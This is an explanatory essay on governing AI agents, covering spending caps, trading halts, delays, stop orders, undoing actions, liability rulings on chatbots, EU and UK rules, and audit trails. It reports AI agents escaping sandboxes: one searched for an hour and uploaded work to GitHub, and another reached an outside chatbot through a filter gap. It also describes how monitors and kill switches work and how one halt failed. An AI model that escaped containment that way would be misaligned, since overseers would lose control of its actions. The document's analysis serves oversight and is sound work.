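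Under their definition of control, an agent follows a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. The group leader could check this by reversing a rule in a test copy of the agent and seeing whether its replies change. If they don't, the rule has no effect, but she can't use this test to find rules she forgot to write.

A bigger gap for governments and companies is that the account covers a single person supervising agents. Baum and colleagues leave open how it would work if the operator is an institution or if several people share the supervision. In a licensing office, for example, the head may want a smaller backlog and the lawyers may want fuller reasons for each refusal. Somebody has to decide which of these goes into the agenda.

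### Permissions and spending caps

Operators can enforce some limits outside the model, so that the limits hold even if the agent doesn't comply. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues intercepts each action before it takes effect and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is, and what it affects. It then checks, without using the language model, whether a rule permits the action. If no rule does, or if the rule-checking program crashes or takes too long, it blocks the action. Forged board minutes like those that fooled the Wall Street Journal's vending agents might still persuade the agent to make everything free, but a rule against prices below cost would block the change.

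The prototype can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, an agent may install software provided that it notifies the head of security by a deadline, and the system raises an alarm if it doesn't. However, the prototype only simulates credential checks.

An agent's permissions should be no wider than its task requires. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), an untested model for governing AI in companies, gives the example of a customer-support agent whose tools have broader permissions than the employee it works for. A customer who manipulates that agent could get it to do things the employee has no permission to do.

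A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody knows what might go wrong, but only if it applies to total spending. The Journal's $80 limit applied to each purchase, so it did not cap the total. The program that enforces a total has to keep its own count, because an agent that loses its records also loses track of what it has spent.

Technical limits can fail when an agent is good at finding ways around them. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and uploaded its work to the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up rather than keep looking. An operator that switches to a more persistent model therefore has to test the same barriers again.

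### Halts and speed bumps in markets

Stock markets have the longest experience of deliberately slowing fast software. After the 2010 flash crash, in which a five-second pause helped stop the fall, US regulators approved price limits for individual shares. Exchanges now prevent trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is usually 5% in either direction. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

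A separate rule normally halts all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. Trading halts again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day if it reaches 20%. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the 7% halt was triggered on four days, and the fall didn't reach 13% on any of them. An industry working group judged that the halts had worked as intended, though nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

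China had a much worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about a minute, and the market closed before 10 a.m. Regulators suspended the rule that day. Hui Chen and colleagues explain in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a halt can cause the fall it is meant to prevent, because investors sell as prices approach the threshold for fear that they won't be able to sell later.

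Halting only part of a market can also disrupt trading in the rest. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders then struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

An office can halt its own agent in a similar way, for example when refusals in one hour reach twice the usual number. Applicants can't see the threshold, so they have no reason to rush. Suppliers' agents might rush, though, if they learn that a buyer's agent will stop ordering once it reaches its monthly cap.

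The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This "speed bump" is too short for a person to use, but it lets the exchange update the prices of certain orders before the fastest traders can take advantage of outdated ones.

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the cost of such races. On the London Stock Exchange, traders raced to exploit an outdated price in each large company's shares about once a minute, and typically won by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Eliminating them would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately by an estimated 17%.

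It is less clear that speed bumps achieve this saving. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three thousandths of a second but exempted some orders. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), by Haoming Chen and colleagues, found that trading became more expensive across the market. A Bank of Canada study, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no effect on trading costs across the market.

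Microsoft's simulated marketplace produced a race to answer first. Agents that buy goods could end such a race by waiting longer before comparing offers. If they collected offers for a minute, answering after one second would bring no advantage over answering after 50.

### Which decisions should wait

A cooling-off period gives people time to change their minds. US buyers can cancel many door-to-door purchases within three business days, and EU consumers can usually return online purchases within 14 days. But when the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers for a 2014 article on the US rule, they reported that few buyers cancelled. To cancel, a buyer has to know about the right, regret the purchase and act in time.

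A delay before a decision takes effect can work even if nobody does anything during it. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared US states before and after changes in their gun laws in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017). Waiting periods of a few days were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides and 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides. Other changes in those states could explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that some violent impulses pass if a person can't act on them immediately.

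Waiting does not calm an agent as it can a person, so a delay helps only if new information arrives or somebody objects. Delays are therefore best suited to decisions that are hard to reverse, affect someone who knows more than the agent, and can be postponed with little harm.

| Decision | Possible wait | What could happen in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a benefit | 14 days, while payments continue | The recipient sends a missing payslip |
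| Pay into a new or changed bank account | One day | The supplier confirms the account by phone |
| Delete customer records | 30 days in a recoverable folder | A colleague finds that the company needs them |
| Sign a long contract | Two days | A lawyer notices an illegal clause |

What happens when a person does not reply matters as much as how long they have to reply. Australia's Robodebt letters gave people time to respond, but if they did not, the computer went ahead and averaged their income. A better rule would send unanswered cases to an officer.

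Routine licences, benefit payments and blocks on stolen bank cards should not have to wait. Payments can be delayed selectively. Since October 2024, for example, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reason to suspect fraud.

### What a stop order needs

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

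In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works as follows, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026):

1. Control Room keeps track of research jobs, including training, evaluation and data processing.
2. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in each job. Depending on the risk, they raise an alarm or pause the job themselves.
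3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
4. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that produces the output checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software can rely on stored permissions for a short time before it checks again. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. The system covers all of the company's frontier research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to others.

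The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the problem or decide to stop. In September, the run ended about 162 minutes after the first question. If an employee had ordered the halt when they acknowledged the alert, Control Room would have ended it after 15 minutes and 35 seconds. Making the halt instant would save only another 35 seconds, whereas an alert after one minute would save 11 minutes.

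Operators can set a system to stop automatically unless someone cancels the stop in time, so that nobody has to wait for a decision. A dead man's handle, for example, brakes a train if the driver lets go. The drawback is that the system also stops when an alarm is false and nobody responds.

Stopping a model doesn't stop everything it has started. If an agent has started an ordinary program on another company's server, that program can keep running. An operator therefore also has to be able to revoke the agent's passwords and cancel its pending orders.

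The safe way to stop an agent depends on its work. If the café owner's licensing agent halts, applications wait, but if a benefits agent halts, families may get no money. The benefits office therefore needs a fallback, such as paying last month's amount again.

Restarting a paused system can cause a new failure. In an earlier outage at OpenAI, a protective mechanism had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models, but other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the queued changes took effect at once and removed many servers from service, disrupting several models for about 30 minutes. Before restarting an agent, an operator should discard or recheck any actions that were queued during the halt.

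Lawmakers disagree about who should be able to order a halt. A bill by US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave the shutdown switch with the companies. According to Stan, experts consulted by Bloomberg doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and the company may not control all of them.

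### Undoing and staged execution

Some actions are much easier to undo than others:

| How far the operator can undo it | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | A price on the company's website | Restoring the earlier price |
| At a cost | An order for goods | A cancellation fee or a loss on resale |
| Only if someone else co-operates | A payment to the wrong account | The recipient or a court returning the money |
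| Not at all | A patient's records sent to a newspaper | Compensation at most |

An action can become harder to undo within seconds. A company can cancel a queued payment, but once the money is sent, it depends on the recipient to return it. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon but accidentally sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. The bank noticed the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a court initially let them keep it. An appeals court ruled for Citibank more than two years after the mistake.

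Staged execution keeps an action reversible for longer. The agent prepares the action, but it takes effect only when a separate step commits it. An email program, for example, can hold a message for 30 seconds after the user presses "send". The licensing agent could write its decisions into a draft register, which another program checks and publishes every evening. The café owner would get her licence a few hours later, but the office could correct a faulty batch before anyone put tables out.

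The program that commits the action needs information other than the agent's own summary, just as a human reviewer does. Staging also can't delay preparatory steps that take effect immediately, such as sending a letter to an applicant.

An office can also introduce a new version of an agent in stages. Suppose it lets the new version decide only 1% of 10,000 daily cases for the first five days. A fault that affects every case would then cause 500 errors instead of 50,000. But a fault that affects one case in a thousand would have only a 39% chance of appearing in those 500 cases, so a trial without errors doesn't rule out rare faults.

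### One payments agent under each control

Suppose a company's agent pays 100 invoices an hour, ten hours a day, at an average of $500. One morning it loses its record of what it has paid and starts paying every invoice twice. It now makes 200 payments an hour, half of them wrong. An accountant checks payments against invoices every evening and discovers the error after ten hours. The formula for exposure gives 200 × 0.5 × 10 = 1,000 wrong payments, worth $500,000.

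| Control | Delay to a normal payment | Duplicates paid | Their value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| **Limits:** daily cap of $600,000 | None | 600 | $300,000 |
| **Limits:** hourly cap of $60,000 | None | 60 | $30,000 |
| **Delay:** two hours | 2 hours | 800 | $400,000 |
| **Delay:** 24 hours | 24 hours | 0 | $0 |
| **Stopping:** 15 minutes 35 seconds after the fault begins | None | 26 | $13,000 |
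| **Stopping:** 162 minutes after the fault begins | None | 270 | $135,000 |
| **Undoing:** the company gets 90% of the money back | None | 1,000, of which 100 stay lost | $500,000, of which $50,000 stays lost |
| **Undoing:** hourly batches with a separate check for duplicates | 30 minutes on average | 0 | $0 |

Both caps are 20% above normal spending, and the agent must stop at either one until a person lets it continue. The agent reaches the hourly cap after 36 minutes but the daily one only after six hours. But if the company's invoices arrive unevenly, the hourly cap will also stop the agent on busy mornings when nothing is wrong.

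The two-hour delay prevents few of the duplicates because the accountant needs ten hours to find them. For a delay shorter than the time to detection:

duplicates paid = duplicates per hour × (hours to detection − hours of delay)

The stopping times come from the OpenAI incident, with and without a prompt order and a 35-second halt. The company could combine a prompt halt with refund requests. If it recovered 90% of the 26 duplicate payments, it would lose about three, worth some $1,300, without delaying normal payments.

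The ranking changes if a fraudster alters the account number on one genuine $5,000 invoice. Total spending stays normal and the invoice appears only once, so the caps, the alarm and the check for duplicates don't catch it. The fraudster will probably have moved the money before anyone asks for it back. A 24-hour delay would give the company time to phone the supplier. If ten of the 1,000 daily payments go to new or changed accounts, the company could hold just those ten and send the rest immediately.

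## Who answers for an agent's decisions

If the fraudster keeps the $5,000, somebody has to bear the loss. Several people and companies contributed to it, though none of them decided to pay a fraudster. An accountant didn't phone the supplier, and a manager had let the agent pay new accounts without approval. A software firm had connected the agent to the payment system, and another company had trained the agent's model.

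### Many contributors and no single decision

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain behind such an agent. A developer trains the model, one or more firms adapt it for a particular job, and a user deploys it. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not what customers will do with it, while users, who know their own business, may never hear about those weaknesses, partly because suppliers keep them confidential. Some risks appear only when the parts work together. The company's agent may read emails accurately and its payment link may work perfectly, but together they can still send money to anyone who emails a convincing change of account.

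It can be just as hard to say when anyone made the decision, since a company may have widened the agent's powers in small steps. A wrong payment in October might result from an instruction given in March, a limit a manager raised in June and a model update in August.

Blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that it had received the command to close. The operators acted on this misleading signal and received much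 of the early blame.

A later case shows that the person in the crumple zone can be partly to blame. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving, and it supervised its safety drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

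Vasquez could have put down her phone, but she couldn't have changed the software or turned the emergency braking back on. An officer who has 12 seconds to approve each decision an agent makes has even less control.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody at all meets the usual conditions for responsibility. His argument runs roughly as follows:

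1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it. They must know enough about how it will behave and be able to make it behave differently.
2. Somebody controls an ordinary machine in this way. The manufacturer fixed its behaviour, and an operator who follows the manual knows what to expect.
3. A learning machine acts on rules that it forms or changes itself, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict its behaviour.
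4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control.
5. Nobody is responsible for those actions, even if they do serious harm.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. His third premise, that the machines learn while they work, doesn't exactly fit most language models. But an agent's behaviour is still hard to predict, because it also depends on its notes, its tools and whatever it reads.

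Critics of the first premise reply that people are often responsible for things they couldn't predict in detail. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite, but controls whether the dog is there. An operator likewise chooses whether to use an agent. This argument works well for harms that a careful operator would expect, such as a benefits agent misreading a payslip, and less well for kinds of harm nobody had imagined.

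Speed weakens the fourth premise in a way that Matthias didn't consider. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, its operator can expect about 80 to 120 errors on 95% of days, if the errors are independent. The operator can hardly call these errors unforeseeable when it knows fairly precisely how many there will be, even if it can't tell whom they will affect.

Other philosophers think there is more than one responsibility gap. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate blame from the duty to explain oneself, the duty of officials to account to the public, and the duty to prevent harm. A compensation fund might pay a victim without anyone explaining the decision. John Danaher argued in 2022 that some gaps could be welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the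 burden of making it. That might comfort a doctor who has to ration intensive care, but a patient's family would still want to know why the machine chose someone else.

Baum and colleagues try to close the gap by asking for an answer before assigning blame. Under their "strict moral answerability", people affected by an agent can demand that whoever set its agenda explain and justify what happened. It is "strict" because that person owes them an answer even if he or she did nothing wrong. Suppose the research-group leader's Secretary Agent turns a student away for a week. The leader could justify this by showing that the other appointments were more urgent, or excuse it by admitting that the agenda was wrong but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

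The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for conduct they had an opportunity to avoid. If the agent leaks a manuscript in a way nobody could have foreseen, the group leader had no such opportunity. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. She could not have stopped that particular leak, but she could have taken precautions against leaks in general when she wrote the agent's agenda.

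If this is right, Matthias's first premise requires too much control. The group leader is answerable because her role required her to guard against leaks and she could take precautions. If her agenda was sound and the software did not follow it, the provider is answerable too. Baum and colleagues argue that each can owe a full answer, so the two need not divide responsibility between them. They expect their approach to produce too many answerable people rather than too few, which they consider the easier problem.

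The approach covers only harms within a person's role and does not settle who pays for them. A family that loses its rent money could get a sincere explanation from the head of the benefits office and still face eviction.

### When a company's agent makes a promise

Courts can decide who pays without settling the philosophical questions, and so far they have mostly treated a chatbot as part of the company that runs it. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

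In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers could travel first and apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but got no refund.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that his reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website,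 and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Rivers didn't explain what testing would have counted as reasonable care. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In 1972, an American appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had reinstated, reasoning that a computer does only what people program it to do. That reasoning is less convincing for a language model, but Rivers reached a similar result without it.

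On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany likewise attributed a chatbot's answers to the beauty company Aesthetify as the company's own conduct, Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports. The chatbot had described Aesthetify's two managing directors as medical specialists, which they weren't. The company's website had never made that claim, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. But the Hamm case led to an order to stop the false claims, not to damages, and the court allowed an appeal.

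A Chinese court reached a different result. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, it promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there and lost in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that the AI could not itself make legally binding promises and that its developer hadn't authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. The court also treated the answer as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault and actual harm (Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*). Neither side appealed, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

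Apparent authority may help explain the difference. An employee can bind a company without permission if the company leads a reasonable customer to think the employee has it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, applies this to chatbots that have a company's branding and an official customer-service role. A passenger has good reason to believe an airline's chatbot about the airline's fares, but Liang had much less reason to think a general chatbot could commit its developer to paying for a wrong answer.

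When someone uses an agent on another party's website, a court may hold the user responsible rather than the agent's developer. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity under US anti-hacking law, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026. On 4 August, a federal appeals court reversed that decision and called the assistant "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to Ballard Spahr (2026). The court considered it likely that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

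The assistant's design mattered to the ruling. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant works from screenshots of the user's own browser. Courts might treat an agent differently if it logs in from its developer's servers. The ruling doesn't settle who pays if the assistant orders the wrong thing. If courts extended their reasoning to those losses, customers would have to pay for the mistakes of software they can't inspect.

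Contracts also need a rule for obvious mistakes. Reed and colleagues point to a model law from the United Nations' trade-law commission. The law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under that rule, a customer who accepts an ordinary discount could rely on the deal, but a journalist who forges board minutes to get free snacks couldn't.

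This test is harder to apply when software acts on both sides. In 2017, after a fault on the exchange Quoine, a trading program sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times its market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against it in 2020 after examining what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. But an agent built on a language model might offer a price that none of its programmers had thought about.

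### Losses that nobody has to pay for

A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper explains that they can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was partly at fault.

Those arguments can defeat a claim in negligence, which generally requires a harm that a careful person would have foreseen and prevented. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many, perhaps most, AI errors may be unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. A company that tested its agent thoroughly and found nothing wrong has a good defence the first time the agent fails, so the victim bears the loss.

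Product liability doesn't require proof of fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court may presume part of this if the technology makes it too hard to prove. The directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If a faulty licensing agent costs the café owner a summer's income, she can't use the directive to recover it from the software's maker. In 2025 the European Commission also dropped a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove.

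| Harm | Whom the victim might sue | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| An airline's agent gives a wrong refund rule | The airline | The loss is too small to be worth a claim |
| A faulty delivery robot injures a pedestrian | The manufacturer | The pedestrian can't prove a defect |
| A lender's agent wrongly refuses a loan | The lender | The lender had no duty to lend |
| A hundred firms' trading agents all sell at once | Nobody obvious | Each firm acted reasonably |

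Small losses can go uncompensated even when the law is clear. Moffatt paid C$125 in tribunal fees and got them back after winning. Suppose an agent overcharges someone C$40, and that person faces the same fees and has a 70% chance of winning. The expected gain is 0.7 × 40 = C$28, but the expected loss in fees is 0.3 × 125 = C$37.50. A sensible customer won't sue, even if 100 others lose C$40 every day. A regulator or a group action can combine the losses, but somebody first has to notice that they have the same cause.

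Strict liability would make operators pay for every wrong decision, whether or not they were careful. It would also give a firm more reason to keep checking its agent where customers would otherwise bear most of the losses from errors. The court in Hangzhou warned that strict liability could hold back innovation, according to Digital Watch. That objection is stronger for the operator of a free chatbot that answers questions on any subject than for a company whose agent sends out bills.

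### Legal authority, reasons, a hearing and an appeal

A company can let almost anyone speak for it, but a public office has only the powers that the law gives it. That limit mattered in the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax official entered details into a computer, which produced a letter that appeared to offer Mr Pintarich a settlement of his tax debt, including interest, for a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. Most of the judges held that the letter wasn't a decision to waive the interest, because no official had made up their mind to do so.

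If an agent issued thousands of such letters an hour, people could rely on documents with no legal force. Legislators can prevent this by stating that a computer's decision counts as an official's, as Australia has done for social security. Germany allows fully automated administrative decisions only if a law permits them and the decision involves no discretion. The city's agent could therefore reject an application because a document was missing, if a law allowed it to, but it couldn't weigh the neighbours' objections on its own.

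Many public bodies have to give reasons for their decisions. Reasons help people decide whether to appeal, and they expose mistakes. Because the tribunal in *Moffatt* set out its figures, any reader can see that it added the two fares wrongly and awarded C$10 too little.

An agent can write individual reasons for thousands of refusals an hour, but those reasons might not match how it made the decisions. Reed and colleagues note that a language model's explanation can be plausible without being true. A reason that people can check for themselves is more useful. If a letter refusing a café owner's application gives the clear pavement as 1.42 metres and the minimum as 1.50, she can check the width with a tape measure. She couldn't do that if the letter said only, "Your application does not adequately protect pedestrians."

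A hearing can let people respond before a decision harms them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed officials to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. It told courts to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. A fast agent makes prior hearings look more burdensome, since the office might have to hold thousands a day. But one faulty rule can make errors very likely for a whole group of people.

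An office could let the agent itself ask for missing evidence and reconsider the case. This would help someone whose payslip got lost, but it would do little for someone who thinks the rule the agent applied is unlawful, unless the agent passes the objection to a person who can change the rule.

Appeals can quickly overwhelm the people who hear them. Suppose an agent decides 2,000 cases an hour for ten hours a day and refuses 10% of them. If 5% of the refusals are appealed, the office gets 100 appeals a day. If each appeal takes three hours, the office needs about 46 officers working 6.5 hours a day. If 20% are appealed, it needs about 185.

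An appeal normally corrects only one case, while the agent keeps applying the same rule to everyone else. Robodebt continued like this through years of tribunal rulings. An office that automates its decisions could instead be required to suspend a rule when an appeal body holds it unlawful, then find and reopen every decision based on it. An agent would be good at finding those decisions, provided the office kept the necessary records.

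### What current rules require

The main rules differ in whom they bind, and some don't apply yet.

| Rule | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use such systems must follow the instructions, monitor them and assign competent people | Postponed to the same dates |
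| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Bans significant decisions about people by automation alone, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Allows most such decisions, with safeguards | In force since February 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Advises organisations on limits, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities | Voluntary, published on 22 January 2026 |

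Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. Gardhouse and colleagues find that this duty falls mainly on the provider that supplies the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to appoint competent overseers with enough training and authority. It doesn't clearly require the deployer to carry out the provider's more complex oversight measures. A provider could therefore design a good review screen that a benefits office hardly uses. A court might read the deployer's duty to follow the provider's instructions more broadly, but no court can rule on that until the duties apply.

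Article 14 also assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and stop or reverse its actions. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many agents. Providers need detailed information about the underlying model to meet their duties, but its developer doesn't have to disclose enough of it. Companies that supply only the tools an agent uses mostly fall outside the Act's main categories.

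Many agents may fall outside the Act's strictest duties. The Act classifies systems partly by their intended purpose, and in one study, experts couldn't clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The high-risk list includes deciding who gets welfare benefits, but probably not licensing café tables. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, the provider of a general-purpose agent can avoid the high-risk category only by excluding high-risk uses consistently in all its relevant documents, so a disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough.

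Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour may change after the assessment. Providers must report a serious incident when they can establish that their system caused it, but the cause is difficult to establish if the model, a tool and a deployer's settings all contributed.

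Individuals cannot sue under the EU's AI Act. They can complain to the authorities or sue under other EU laws, so enforcement of the Act depends mostly on regulators. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and only some of them work on enforcement. Its senior technical staff earn a base salary of about $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR, the nonprofit that measures agents' time horizons.

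Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, generally forbids decisions about people made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An organisation therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off at the end. The GDPR doesn't protect companies, so the café owner may lose this protection if she runs her business through one.

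In February 2026, the UK replaced that general ban with permission for organisations to make most significant decisions by automation alone. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so one that a person approved in 12 seconds might still count. An operator in the EU must find an exception before starting, whereas many people in the UK get a human review only if they ask, so some who would win may never get one.

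*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal framework specifically for agents, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers and access from the start and to decide when a person must approve its actions. This advice suits agents better than a general demand for oversight, but it is voluntary.

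UK financial regulation also deals with many contributors, by making named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a firm. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), can act against a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A senior manager can change the budget or switch off the agent, which a junior reviewer usually can't. But a review for the FCA warned that agents could make it hard to identify who is responsible or to exercise meaningful control, according to Reed and colleagues.

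### What an audit trail must record

An audit trail is a record that lets others reconstruct what an agent did, what information it used and under whose authority it acted. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but someone whose application an agent refuses overnight may have only the refusal letter.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, lists six kinds of information that a record should contain. For the café's refusal, they might look like this:

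| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | The application, and the street plan with its date |
| Logic | The model's version, its instructions and the pavement rule it applied |
| Links to other systems | The result that came back from the business register |
| Signs of quality | A warning that part of the street plan was unreadable |
| Human involvement | Which officer reviewed the refusal, what she saw and whether she changed it |
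| Time | When each step happened, with proof that nobody has altered the record |

Solozobov distinguishes a record that lets an auditor repeat a decision from one that lets the auditor judge it. If the office saved only the model and its inputs, an auditor might be able to reproduce the refusal. To judge whether the refusal was right, the auditor also has to know that a newer street plan was available and the agent didn't use it.

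Solozobov judges that a simple rule-based program provides five of the six parts automatically, while a system of agents provides none of them fully. The agents spread a decision over many steps, leave evidence in different companies' systems and make it unclear who had authority. This is one independent researcher's analysis, not a test of real systems, but it suggests that operators have to design the record before they start using an agent.

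A "hash chain" can reveal later changes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code. Each record includes the code of the one before it:

codeₙ = hash(recordₙ + codeₙ₋₁)

If somebody alters record 50, its code no longer matches the copy stored in record 51. An office could recalculate all the later codes to hide the change, so an outside body should receive a copy of the latest code every day. These codes can't show whether a record was true when the agent wrote it.

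An agent identifier links the record of a decision to somebody who can answer for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses such identifiers, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. For a decision to be traceable, the identifier would need to show which copy of the agent acted, who operates it, which model it runs on, and what authority it had at the time. If the city's agent asks a mapping company's agent to measure the pavement, the second agent's record should include the first one's identifier. Otherwise, the measurement can be traced back only to the mapping company. A digital signature can make the identifier hard to fake.

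Identifiers for citizens' agents could also let officials track a person from one office to another. A possible compromise is to make the identifiers work like car number plates, which anyone can note but only people with a legal reason can use to look up the owner.

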